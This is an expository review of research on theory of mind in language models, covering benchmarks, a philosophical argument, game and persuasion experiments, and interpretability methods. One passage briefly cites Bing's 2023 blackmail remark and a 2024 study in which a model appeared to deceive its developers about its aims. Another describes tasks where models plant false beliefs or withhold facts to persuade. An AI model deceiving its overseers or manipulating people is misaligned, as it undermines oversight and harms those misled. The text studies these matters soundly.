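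Finally, these results come from one model, GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and tested that November. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a newer model. GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and de Haan and colleagues found that models that reason first do better on altered stories. The method needs access to word probabilities, which ruled out Claude 3.5, but researchers could ask any model each question a hundred times and count the answers. They could also ask "would" in both settings, replace the mixed films with something Alex can pick from, and ask beforehand how likely each belief and desire is.

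### Testing the links separately

An older set of tests, BigToM, covers both directions but scores each answer for correctness rather than for consistency with the model's other answers. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) started from a causal diagram in which a character's perceptions lead to beliefs, and beliefs and desires lead to actions. GPT-4 filled in the diagram with 200 situations. The researchers then made 25 versions of each, 5,000 in all, by changing what the character sees or does and what the question is about.

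In one type of question, the model must infer a character's belief from what she has seen. For example, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor should believe that the jug holds almond milk if she sees the swap, and oat milk if she doesn't. In a second type, the model must predict what Noor will do, which requires working out her belief first. In a third type, the model must infer a belief from an action. Mei, a pearl diver, has spotted an oyster that she thinks contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. The story doesn't mention whether Mei saw this, only that she dives down to collect the oyster. The model has to infer that she still expects a pearl.

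After one worked example, GPT-4 predicted actions correctly in both the true-belief and the false-belief version of at least 98% of the situations. When it had to infer beliefs from actions, it got both versions right for only about half.

People also found the backward questions difficult, getting 82% right when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false. If their success on the two versions was independent, they would get both right about 59% of the time, not far above GPT-4's 53% on the stories that left out the character's original belief. Gandhi and colleagues think the difficulty comes from uncertainty about whether the character noticed the change. An action often has several plausible explanations, so a model that does worse on backward questions than on forward ones may still be using one consistent account.

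*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about newer models, though only about the forward direction. The researchers used 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary carries it to the supermarket checkout. They asked 21 models whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable.

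GPT-5 correctly answered more than 95% of the questions about what the characters knew, but scored at least 30% lower on questions about what they would do. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 93% to 41%, which is worse than guessing between the two options. It must often have answered that a character was unaware of a problem but predicted that she would act on it. The reasoning model o1-preview was best at predicting behaviour, scoring 84%. Most models did even worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

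These mismatches are easier to interpret than the ones in the fruit setting, because Gu and colleagues also report that people are more consistent across the three types of question. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers kept a story only if all three human annotators agreed that the character wouldn't know about the problem and would act accordingly.

An engineer can also build the consistency in. The system in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) has a language model estimate how likely each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief, and a separate program then applies Bayes' rule. The consistency comes from the whole system, since the language model only supplies forward predictions. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes newer work that uses estimates like these as a training signal to teach the language model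 to make the backward inference by itself. The questions about Jason and Alex would be worth giving to such a model.

### Could a language model have a causal theory at all?

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks that experiments like these can have only one outcome. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues as follows:

1. A theory of mind is a causal theory, with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
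2. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
3. Therefore, language models do not have a theory of mind.

He also argues that a chatbot can't really assert anything, or pray, because a speaker must intend to affect someone's mind and so needs a concept of mental states.

The first premise is controversial because people may simulate one another instead of using a theory. Tiehen sets this possibility aside and asks readers who accept it to treat his conclusion as conditional. Even if people do use a causal theory, other systems might not need one. If a model could reliably predict and explain behaviour in some other way, it would have the ability that Premack and Woodruff defined, though it would not exercise it as people do.

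For the second premise, Tiehen relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes knowing which things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The same figures would also fit the theory that prayer brings rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) can be higher than P(rain) even if P(rain | *do*(prayer)), the probability of rain when someone makes people pray, is not. Pearl concludes that no system can infer causes from such associations unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Tiehen adds that a standard language model starts with none and learns only which words tend to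 follow which.

The best reply is that a language model's training text, unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, contains reports of experiments, repair manuals, and arguments about whether prayer works, including the economists' explanation. The statistics of this text therefore carry information about causes that the table lacks. Tiehen could answer that the model learns only which causal sentences people write, without understanding them. He may be right, but he would need an argument about understanding, since Pearl's result concerns data with no causal information in it.

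Reinforcement learning also weakens the premise, because the scores give a model evidence about the effects of its own actions, which are a kind of intervention. But that evidence is mostly about what earns a good score, and it may teach the model little about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour in general.

Tiehen acknowledges that models' scores on theory-of-mind tests, taken at face value, would refute his argument. He suggests that models get those scores without a causal theory. People need a theory because they can't see each other's mental states, but a language model has direct access to the *words* for mental states. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as "crying", so a model can learn how the two words go together without inferring a hidden cause.

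*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines a Qwen model's internal activity and finds that the model answers false-belief questions partly by tracking any mismatch between a representation and the world, including when the representation is an outdated photograph. Associations between words for mental states would not explain this, but a general mismatch detector isn't a causal theory of mind either.

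Tiehen also says that regular lying or blackmail by a model in pursuit of its goals would change his mind. He would find this far more convincing than any test score, because a model with a theory of mind should use it constantly to achieve its goals. He was unimpressed by the cases he knew of, such as Microsoft's Bing telling the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023 that it could blackmail him but doing nothing further. He allows that a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others, in which a model appeared to deceive its developers about its aims, may be relevant.

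This isn't a very good test of his second premise. A model could understand minds well and still seldom lie, because it has no goals that lying would serve or because its developers trained it to be honest. A model that does lie could have learned to do so from the many liars in its training text, just as Tiehen thinks models learn the answers to false-belief stories.

A model's predictions and explanations could be perfectly consistent without the model having any grasp of causes, because Bayes' rule holds for any single set of probabilities, including ones that record only which things go together. A better test would compare observing something with bringing it about. Suppose that villagers who expect a flood tie a blue thread round their wrists. In one version of the story, Tom comes to breakfast wearing a thread he tied himself, and in the other, his sister tied it on while he was asleep.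 A model that understands the thread as an effect of the belief will say that Tom expects a flood only when he tied it himself, while a model that has learned only that threads go with expecting floods will say so both times.

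## Do models act on what they infer about others?

Suppose a language model manages Tom's calendar, and his meeting has moved out of room 4. If asked, the model would answer that Tom still thinks the meeting is in room 4, but this helps Tom only if the model also sends him the new room number. The use claim is that a model chooses its own actions based on what it infers about others. To support it, we need evidence of what the model does when nobody asks it about Tom's beliefs.

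*Position* distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour or report its mental states, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. When testing people, measuring only the literal kind is usually enough, because a colleague who knows that Tom is heading for the wrong room will normally use that knowledge in deciding what to do. *Position* argues that we can't assume the same of a language model.

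### Playing against someone who always plays rock

*Position* measures functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward that the best possible player would have earned minus the reward that the model earned, added up over all the steps:

functional regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward at step t, and r*ₜ is the reward of a player who responds as well as possible to this particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and scores 1 point a round. Someone who chooses at random wins, draws and loses equally often, so they average 0 and have a regret of 1 point a round. Random play is a good defence against an opponent who tries to predict your moves, but it doesn't take advantage of one who never changes.

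The researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents who always played the same move. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, predicted its opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time. Yet its regret, the points it lost compared with playing the best move, was 0.971 a round, about the same as for random play. If it had always played the best reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been only 0.048, all of it from the 3.2% of rounds it predicted wrongly. Against a player who plays rock, for example, expecting scissors would lead it to play rock and draw, which scores 1 point less than a win. Expecting paper would lead it to play scissors and lose, which scores 2 points less. The average shortfall is 1.5 points, and 1.5 × 0.032 = 0.048.

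The 96.8% probably doesn't show much insight into the opponent. After a few rounds, the record of the opponent's moves reads "rock, rock, rock", and language models learn in training to continue repetitive text. A simple program that kept a table of past moves and rewards predicted 97.4% of moves and had a regret of 0.083. It learned a habit without representing the opponent's beliefs or desires.

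A model's high regret may also have little to do with how well it infers what others will do. In another experiment, the researchers told Llama-3 70B which move its opponent was about to make, so it had nothing left to infer. Its regret was still 0.238 a round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed getting the highest reward. So some of its difficulty was in working out the best reply from the scoring rules and a long record of past rounds.

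A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 reversed the pattern. It had a regret of 0.074 against single-move opponents, although it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Following its own predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544. But against opponents whose moves depended on the previous round, its regret rose to 0.906. Prediction accuracy and regret are therefore not safe substitutes for each other, and success against a very predictable opponent is weak evidence of how a model will do against a slightly more complicated one.

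### Forgetting that Mary doesn't know

In the stories by Gu and colleagues, such as the one about Mary and the mouldy crisps, models usually recognised what a character didn't know but often failed to take it into account when predicting what the character would do. Most did even worse at judging whether the character had behaved reasonably. GPT-5 got 40.0% of these judgements right and Llama-3.1-405B only 10.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's score is so far below chance that it suggests the model was consistently applying a different standard, probably judging Mary's purchase by whether the crisps were mouldy rather than by what she knew.

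All three questions are about Mary's mind or behaviour, so none tests how a model acts. They do help distinguish a model that lacks information from one that has it but fails to use it. Before asking the harder questions, Gu and colleagues reminded three models of the answer each had given about what the character knew.

| Model | Predicting behaviour | With the reminder | Judging behaviour | With the reminder |
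|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |

Telling the models to think step by step helped them predict behaviour much less than the reminder did. In judging behaviour, it helped Claude much less than the reminder did, GPT-4o about as much, and Llama, which scored 35.2%, more. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying it towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

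The reminder repeats the model's own answer, so it adds no new information, but it does hint that the character's ignorance matters. A calendar assistant has to work out without such a hint that what Tom knows is relevant.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop using real conversations in which people gave counselling, offered emotional support or asked for a donation. Most of the 14 models identified at least 80% of the speakers' mental states correctly. The researchers then gave the models a description of a speaker's state of mind, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations came next. Most models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. The task is unusual, because people seldom have to predict how a conversation will continue without having heard any of it, and the models did better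 as the researchers restored the dialogue. But an expert answered all 20 sampled items correctly, so the descriptions did contain enough information.

### Choosing the same word

Researchers can test whether a model acts on what another player knows by changing only that knowledge and seeing whether the model's choice changes. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game called EAST, in which two copies of a model try to pick the same word without communicating. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, choosing from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

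| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | The word suits both jobs |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon cannot aim for a word that suits a tailor, so the tailor has to choose the surgeon's word |
| Neither player | Bicycle | It is the only word that has nothing to do with either job |

Both players also learn from the instructions who knows what. Fourteen models played 90 games each, 1,260 in total, covering ten pairs of jobs, the three states of knowledge and three wordings of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near 100% when both players knew the other's job and when only one did. When neither knew, it did poorly unless the prompt included an instruction to think about what the other player knew.

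Most of the others were small models with downloadable weights. When only one player knew the other's job, they typically agreed on the expected word in 20–30% of games. When neither knew, they almost always failed without the extra prompting, usually because at least one player chose the word for its own job. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in one game in 16.

The tailor's choice is the most informative part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. In both conditions, the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon. The tailor's instructions differ only in whether the surgeon knows about the tailor, and this changes the expected word between "stitches" and "scalpel". A model with fixed word associations would choose the same word both times, so switching is good evidence that the other player's knowledge affected the choice.

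The scoring is open to question, however, because the "right" word is partly a convention. If both players always chose the alphabetically first word, they would agree on "bicycle" and win every game with this set of words. But Rocca and colleagues would expect that choice only when neither player knew the other's job. Even then, a surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might reasonably guess that the other player works with cloth and choose "stitches".

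Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the words it invented may have suited its own associations particularly well. Rocca and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to have people play the game. Until they do, we don't know whether two people would agree on "bicycle" more often than the models did.

### Hints for a partner and an eavesdropper

Two copies of a model cooperate unusually easily because they have the same associations. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) shows how much this can matter. In the board game Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Alice has to communicate a three-digit code to Bob by giving hints for the keywords in those positions. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Eve hears the hints and tries to guess the code too.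 She doesn't know the keywords, but she learns more about them every round because the players reveal the code after guessing. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear only to someone who knows the keywords.

Simple programs that choose words by how similarly people use them in text played better together than any team of language models, without needing to infer what their partner was thinking. But when they took Bob's place and had to interpret hints that people had written, they lost all ten games, four of which the human partners they replaced had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best language model in this role, winning about 17% of the time. Ten games is a small sample, and people had written the hints for a human partner, but a test with an unfamiliar partner is clearly much harder to pass by relying on shared associations.

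Lupu and colleagues also had models in Alice's role predict Eve's guess. All the models except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would guess the code correctly, but she did so about 52% of the time. The researchers conclude that newer reasoning models, such as o1, are worse than the older Llama at taking Eve's perspective.

The percentages alone don't support that conclusion. Each model had to predict a single code for Eve's guess. If she is right half the time and spreads her mistakes over the other 23 possible codes, the correct code is the best prediction every time. Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. The first turn is more revealing, because Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. The other models still predicted that she would get the code right, and only Llama pointed out that she had no information. If those models really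 expected her to succeed, they should have chosen different hints.

### Working together in a house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of agents in a simulated 3D house. Its 300 tasks involve things like opening a fridge or putting an object on a particular table. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet to use, while only another can reach it. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what the others know, such as whether a teammate thinks the fridge is open.

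The researchers created a standard and a hard set of tasks and ran every task three times with each of seven models. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, yet the models answered the belief questions correctly 45.0% of the time on average. This contrast exaggerates the gap, because it compares succeeding three times out of three with the average for a single run. Here are the single-run averages for both:

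| Model | Standard: completed the task | Standard: answered about beliefs | Hard: completed the task | Hard: answered about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
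| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard tasks, the models were still far better at answering than at acting. On the standard tasks, they did equally well at both on average, though the two Gemini models were better at acting. The last three models' scores are probably too low, because some of their runs were missing and Juneja and colleagues counted those as failures. The percentages are also consistent with about 40 tasks in each set, although the paper reports 150.

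The way the researchers made the hard tasks helps to explain the difference. A coding agent wrote new tasks using earlier ones as examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. This method favours tasks that models cannot complete, whether or not they can answer the questions about beliefs, so we would expect it to produce a gap between answering and acting. The hard tasks are not difficult only for those three models, though, since Gemini-Pro's completion rate also fell, from 39.2% to 6.7%.

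It is less clear why the models answered more belief questions correctly on the hard tasks. There may be less to keep track of at the end when agents get little done and tell each other little.

To guard against auxiliary demands, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete each task when everyone had all the private information before accepting it. Failures are therefore unlikely to come from an inability to perform basic actions, such as opening a fridge. But sharing all the information removes the need to plan who should tell whom, in what order and with how few messages. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In some, an agent told a teammate about the right cabinet only after the teammate had used the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a teammate to act in a room that the teammate could not enter. An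 agent could make these mistakes because it had lost track of what its teammates knew, or because it had kept track but planned badly.

### Changing what someone believes

A model can also use its knowledge of minds to influence what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* turns the Sally story into such a task. The researchers ask the model to give Sally a false belief instead of asking where she will look. The model can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, so it might have Sally watch the marble go into the basket, send her out and then move the marble to the box.

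Every task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model answered questions about a story where someone had already achieved the same goals, so the two versions can be compared task by task. In 440 tasks, the goals included creating at least one false belief.

| Model | Did both | Only answered correctly | Only acted correctly | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
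| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 84% of the tasks but carried out only 34% of them. GPT-5 answered correctly for 77% and carried out 80%, and it was the only model to do better than the human participants. It carried out 74 of the 102 tasks where it got a question wrong. Testing with questions alone would have overestimated Gemini and missed much of what GPT-5 could do.

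These tasks are simpler than real deception because the characters always go where the model sends them and never become suspicious. A model could also succeed by using the rule that people believe an object is where they last saw it. The same rule could explain where the apes looked in the film experiments.

A harder test requires the model to find out what the other person thinks. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced a persuasion game called MindGames, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. The persuader must get a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target knows only some of the facts about the proposals and at first prefers C, but it would prefer B if it knew them all. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals certain facts and withholds others,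 depending on what the target already knows and cares about.

The first target was a bot that changed its choice only when new facts gave it reason to. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information. When the instructions stated what the bot knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 did very well. When o3 had to find this out for itself, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well either way. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning with a theory of mind. A narrower reading is that o3 could use information about the bot's mind once it had it, but failed to ask for it or to put the answers together. Telling o3 to question the bot before trying to persuade it would help show which of these two steps failed.

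The researchers then replaced the bot with people, who played the bot's part in one experiment and acted on their own views in another. This time o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see information about the target's mind. People respond to confident, well-written arguments as well as to relevant facts, so a persuader can succeed without working out what they think. A model's success in persuading people is therefore weak evidence for the use claim, unless researchers show that it tailored its arguments to each person.

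### Finding the missing step

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for a model that answers well but acts badly. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it without a prompt, or have representations of other minds that aren't connected to its choice of action. The effect of the reminders on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the second explanation. Llama-3's losses when it already knew its opponent's move suggest that a model may also know what the other player will do but be bad at working out how to respond.

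Researchers could tell these apart by giving a model more and more help with the same task and seeing when it starts to succeed. For the calendar assistant, the steps might look like this:

| What the model gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| A record showing that Tom has not opened the message about room 9 | Work out what Tom believes, see that it matters, decide what to do and do it |
| The same record, and a question about where Tom thinks the meeting is | See that its answer matters, decide what to do and do it |
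| A statement that Tom thinks the meeting is in room 4 | See that this matters, decide what to do and do it |
| The same statement, and an instruction to get Tom to the right room | Decide what to do and do it |
| An instruction to send Tom the new room number | Send the message |

If the model sends the reminder only after someone has asked it about Tom, it had the information but didn't use it unprompted. If it answers the question wrongly but acts well when told what Tom believes, it has trouble working out his beliefs. If it fails even when it only has to send the message, the problem is in using the messaging tool. The test should also include a version in which Tom has already read the message, so that a model that sends everyone a reminder doesn't pass.

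A test like this can reveal whether the model notices unprompted that Tom's mistake matters, which no question about him could. But if Tom usually ignores his messages, the model might remind him every time without considering what he knows today. To check for this, the researchers could have Tom reply to Anne, for once, that he will see her in room 9. A model that goes by his habits would remind him anyway instead of recognizing that he already knows the room.

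But a model could pass this version too by following the rule "send a reminder unless the person has opened the message or mentioned the new room". Whenever we add a case that the rule gets wrong, someone can add an exception to cover it. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a more direct experiment in which researchers change a model's internal representation of another player's belief during a cooperative card game such as Hanabi and see whether the model plays a different card. According to the book, no one was known to have tried this as of October 2026.

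## What can the inside of a model show?

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while processing a story, change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists cannot do this with children or chimpanzees. The method allows a direct test of the representation claim, that a model has internal states that represent others' mental states and cause its answers.

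### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final word to calculate how likely each possible next word is. The numbers in these lists are the model's activity.

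A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from this activity. For the story of Sally's marble, it might take this form:

P(Sally thinks "basket") = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activity at the end of the story, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The researcher collects many such stories, and Sally watches the marble move in half of them. The researcher then adjusts w and b until the probe is usually right about what she thinks. If the probe is also right about new stories, the activity carries information about her belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with the old philosophical idea that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature.

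A probe may read information that the model does not use to produce its answer. The sound of a car's engine carries information about its speed, but muffling the engine does not slow the car. The probe may also detect something other than a belief. If Sally is wrong in exactly the stories where she leaves the room, a probe that detects only the word "leaves" will get a perfect score.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activity affects its answer. Suppose the model is asked where Sally will look for her marble. In the first story, Sally is outside when the marble moves from the basket to the box, and the model answers "basket". In the second, she sees the move, and the model answers "box". The researcher runs the model on the second story and saves its activity at one word and one layer. The researcher then runs the model on the first story, but puts the saved activity in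 the same place. If the answer becomes "box", something in the saved activity influences the answer. A related method, steering, shifts the activity in a chosen direction instead of replacing it.

Even then, the researcher may not have copied anything like a belief. By the last few layers, the model's next word is usually determined, so the saved activity may contain little more than "box". The best experiments use pairs of stories in which copying the answer would produce a different word from copying an earlier step.

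### When an internal state counts as a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a model represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use this information to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the thing.

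Harding's criterion about misrepresentation concerns the model's errors about Sally's beliefs, which are easy to confuse with Sally's own errors about the marble. If she wrongly thinks the marble is in the basket and the model has a state that stands for this belief, the model represents her correctly. It misrepresents her if it has the same state when she has watched the marble move. Harding includes this criterion because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, just as representation should explain its successes. Researchers could therefore collect the stories that a model gets wrong and check whether its internal state is wrong in the same way.

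*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets similar conditions for information and use but rejects the condition for misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A correct map, for instance, explains a walker's safe arrival only if she also reads it properly. Another objection is that Harding ties each verdict to a particular task, which makes the verdicts less general. This matters for theory of mind because finding a state that a model uses only to answer "Where will Sally look?" is a much smaller discovery than finding one that it also uses to decide what to tell her.

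*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They were written for a model's own beliefs about the world, so they need some changes before they fit a model's representation of what Sally believes.

| Standard | For the model's own beliefs | For what it represents about Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually matches the facts | The state usually matches what Sally thinks, even when she is wrong |
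| Coherence | A statement and its opposite do not both come out as likely | Sally does not come out as believing both |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state serves for geography, medicine and other subjects | The same kind of state serves for Sally's marble and Noor's milk |
| Use | The state affects what the model writes | The state affects what the model writes about Sally or does for her |

### Reading and steering beliefs in Mistral-7B

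*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early attempt to find such states. Zhu and colleagues gave the small open model Mistral-7B stories from BigToM, a dataset by Gandhi and colleagues. In one story, a coworker swaps the oat milk in Noor's jug for almond milk. Each story ended with a statement, in this case about what the jug contains. They trained probes on every attention head to read whether the statement was true in the story and whether the character would think it was true. They treat the first as the model's own belief.

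Probes on many attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. Most heads were useless for detecting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

Noor's belief is harder to read. The milk changes whether or not she sees it, so a statement is true if it names the new milk. But whether Noor believes the statement depends on both the milk it names and whether she saw the swap. If a head held these two facts separately, a probe of this kind could correctly classify at most three of the four combinations, or 75%. Scores above 80% therefore suggest that some heads had already combined them, although the best of many heads will always score well partly by luck.

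Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table shows how often the model was right when the character saw the change, how often it was right when she didn't, and how often it was right in both versions of the same story.

| Model and direction of the push | Saw the change | Didn't see it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
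| Mistral-7B, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, towards "she believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "she believes it and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

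A probe could read the character's belief from inside Mistral, but pushing the model along the direction that best revealed that belief barely changed its answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal about the facts overpowered the signal about the belief.

The direction that combined the character's belief with the facts worked much better. The push is the same for every story, so it gives the model no information about whether Noor saw the swap, but it can offset a general bias towards answering with the facts. Since Mistral then got both versions right far more often, it probably had some information about what Noor saw that its usual answers did not reflect. In DeepSeek, however, the push raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points but hardly changed how often the model got both versions right, so it mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

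The same directions also had some effect on other questions. They raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of characters with mistaken beliefs from 30% to 40%. Its accuracy at inferring a mistaken belief from an action rose from 22% to 38%, but its accuracy at inferring a true belief fell from 91% to 73%.

### The lookback mechanism

Probes and steering can show that a model uses information about a belief without showing how. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps a model uses to track beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B, and repeats the central experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

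In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and unless otherwise stated, neither person sees what the other does. The model has to answer questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", and should reply "unknown" if the person in question has no way of knowing.

A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of the ticket to the coat and gives the other half to the owner, and matching the halves later brings back the coat. In the model, one copy of a label sits beside some information in the story, and another copy reaches a later word where the model needs that information. An attention head matches the copies and fetches it. For the question about Carla's cup, the steps are:

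1. Ordering labels: the model labels people, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. Bob is person 1 and Carla is person 2, whatever their names are. In the same way, the cup is container 2 and the coffee is drink 2.
2. Binding lookback: at the word "coffee", the model stores "person 2" and "container 2" beside "drink 2". The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the final word of the prompt. There they match the stored pair, and the model fetches "drink 2".
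3. Answer lookback: "drink 2" matches the copy of that label at the word "coffee", and the model fetches the word itself.

The best evidence for this comes from a patching experiment. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and both drinks are new. Carla now has tea, which is drink 1, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers ran the model on this story and copied its activity at the final word into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. Copying from a layer after the 56th changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as it would if they had copied the answer itself. But copying from a layer between 34 and 52 changed it to "beer".

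"Beer" wasn't the right answer in either run, and the story about tea doesn't mention it, so the copied activity can't have contained the word. It must have contained something like "drink 1", which refers to tea in one story and beer in the other.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found a visibility lookback that makes this possible. The model forms a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later words use a copy of that label to fetch information about Carla, probably her ordering label. Patching the sentence alone changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the later words alone changed it after layer 31. Between those layers, patching either alone had little effect, but patching both changed the answer, as we would expect if the label and its copy had to match.

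Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly. The three models were also the only ones out of fifteen to score above 80% both with and without observation, so the results don't show how less successful models handle these stories.

The experiments are strong evidence that the labels exist and affect the answers, but it is less clear that the labels stand for *beliefs*. When nobody can observe anyone else, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", so the model can answer from a record of who did what. The instructions also state that characters believe only what they have done or observed. The version in which Bob watches Carla requires more than that record, but it concerns whether he knows something, not whether he is mistaken about it.

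Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same mechanism in BigToM, which does include false beliefs. Patching in activity from an unrelated story could change an answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". But the labels occupied different parts of the activity than in the restaurant stories, which counts against the mechanism being uniform. When the researchers added a third person, container and drink, none of the models consistently succeeded on stories where characters could observe one another.

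### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Someone who answers a false-belief question has to remember where an object was and ignore where it is now. To test whether answering also depends on thinking about minds, psychologists use a control that Zaitchik introduced with preschool children in 1990. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the participant has to say where it is in the photograph. Researchers call this the false-photograph task, although the photograph is only out of date. The task requires the same kind of memory as the Sally story but no reasoning about beliefs.

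The control became important in brain research. A region called the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds, but some disagree. Callejas and others ask in the title of a 2011 paper whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

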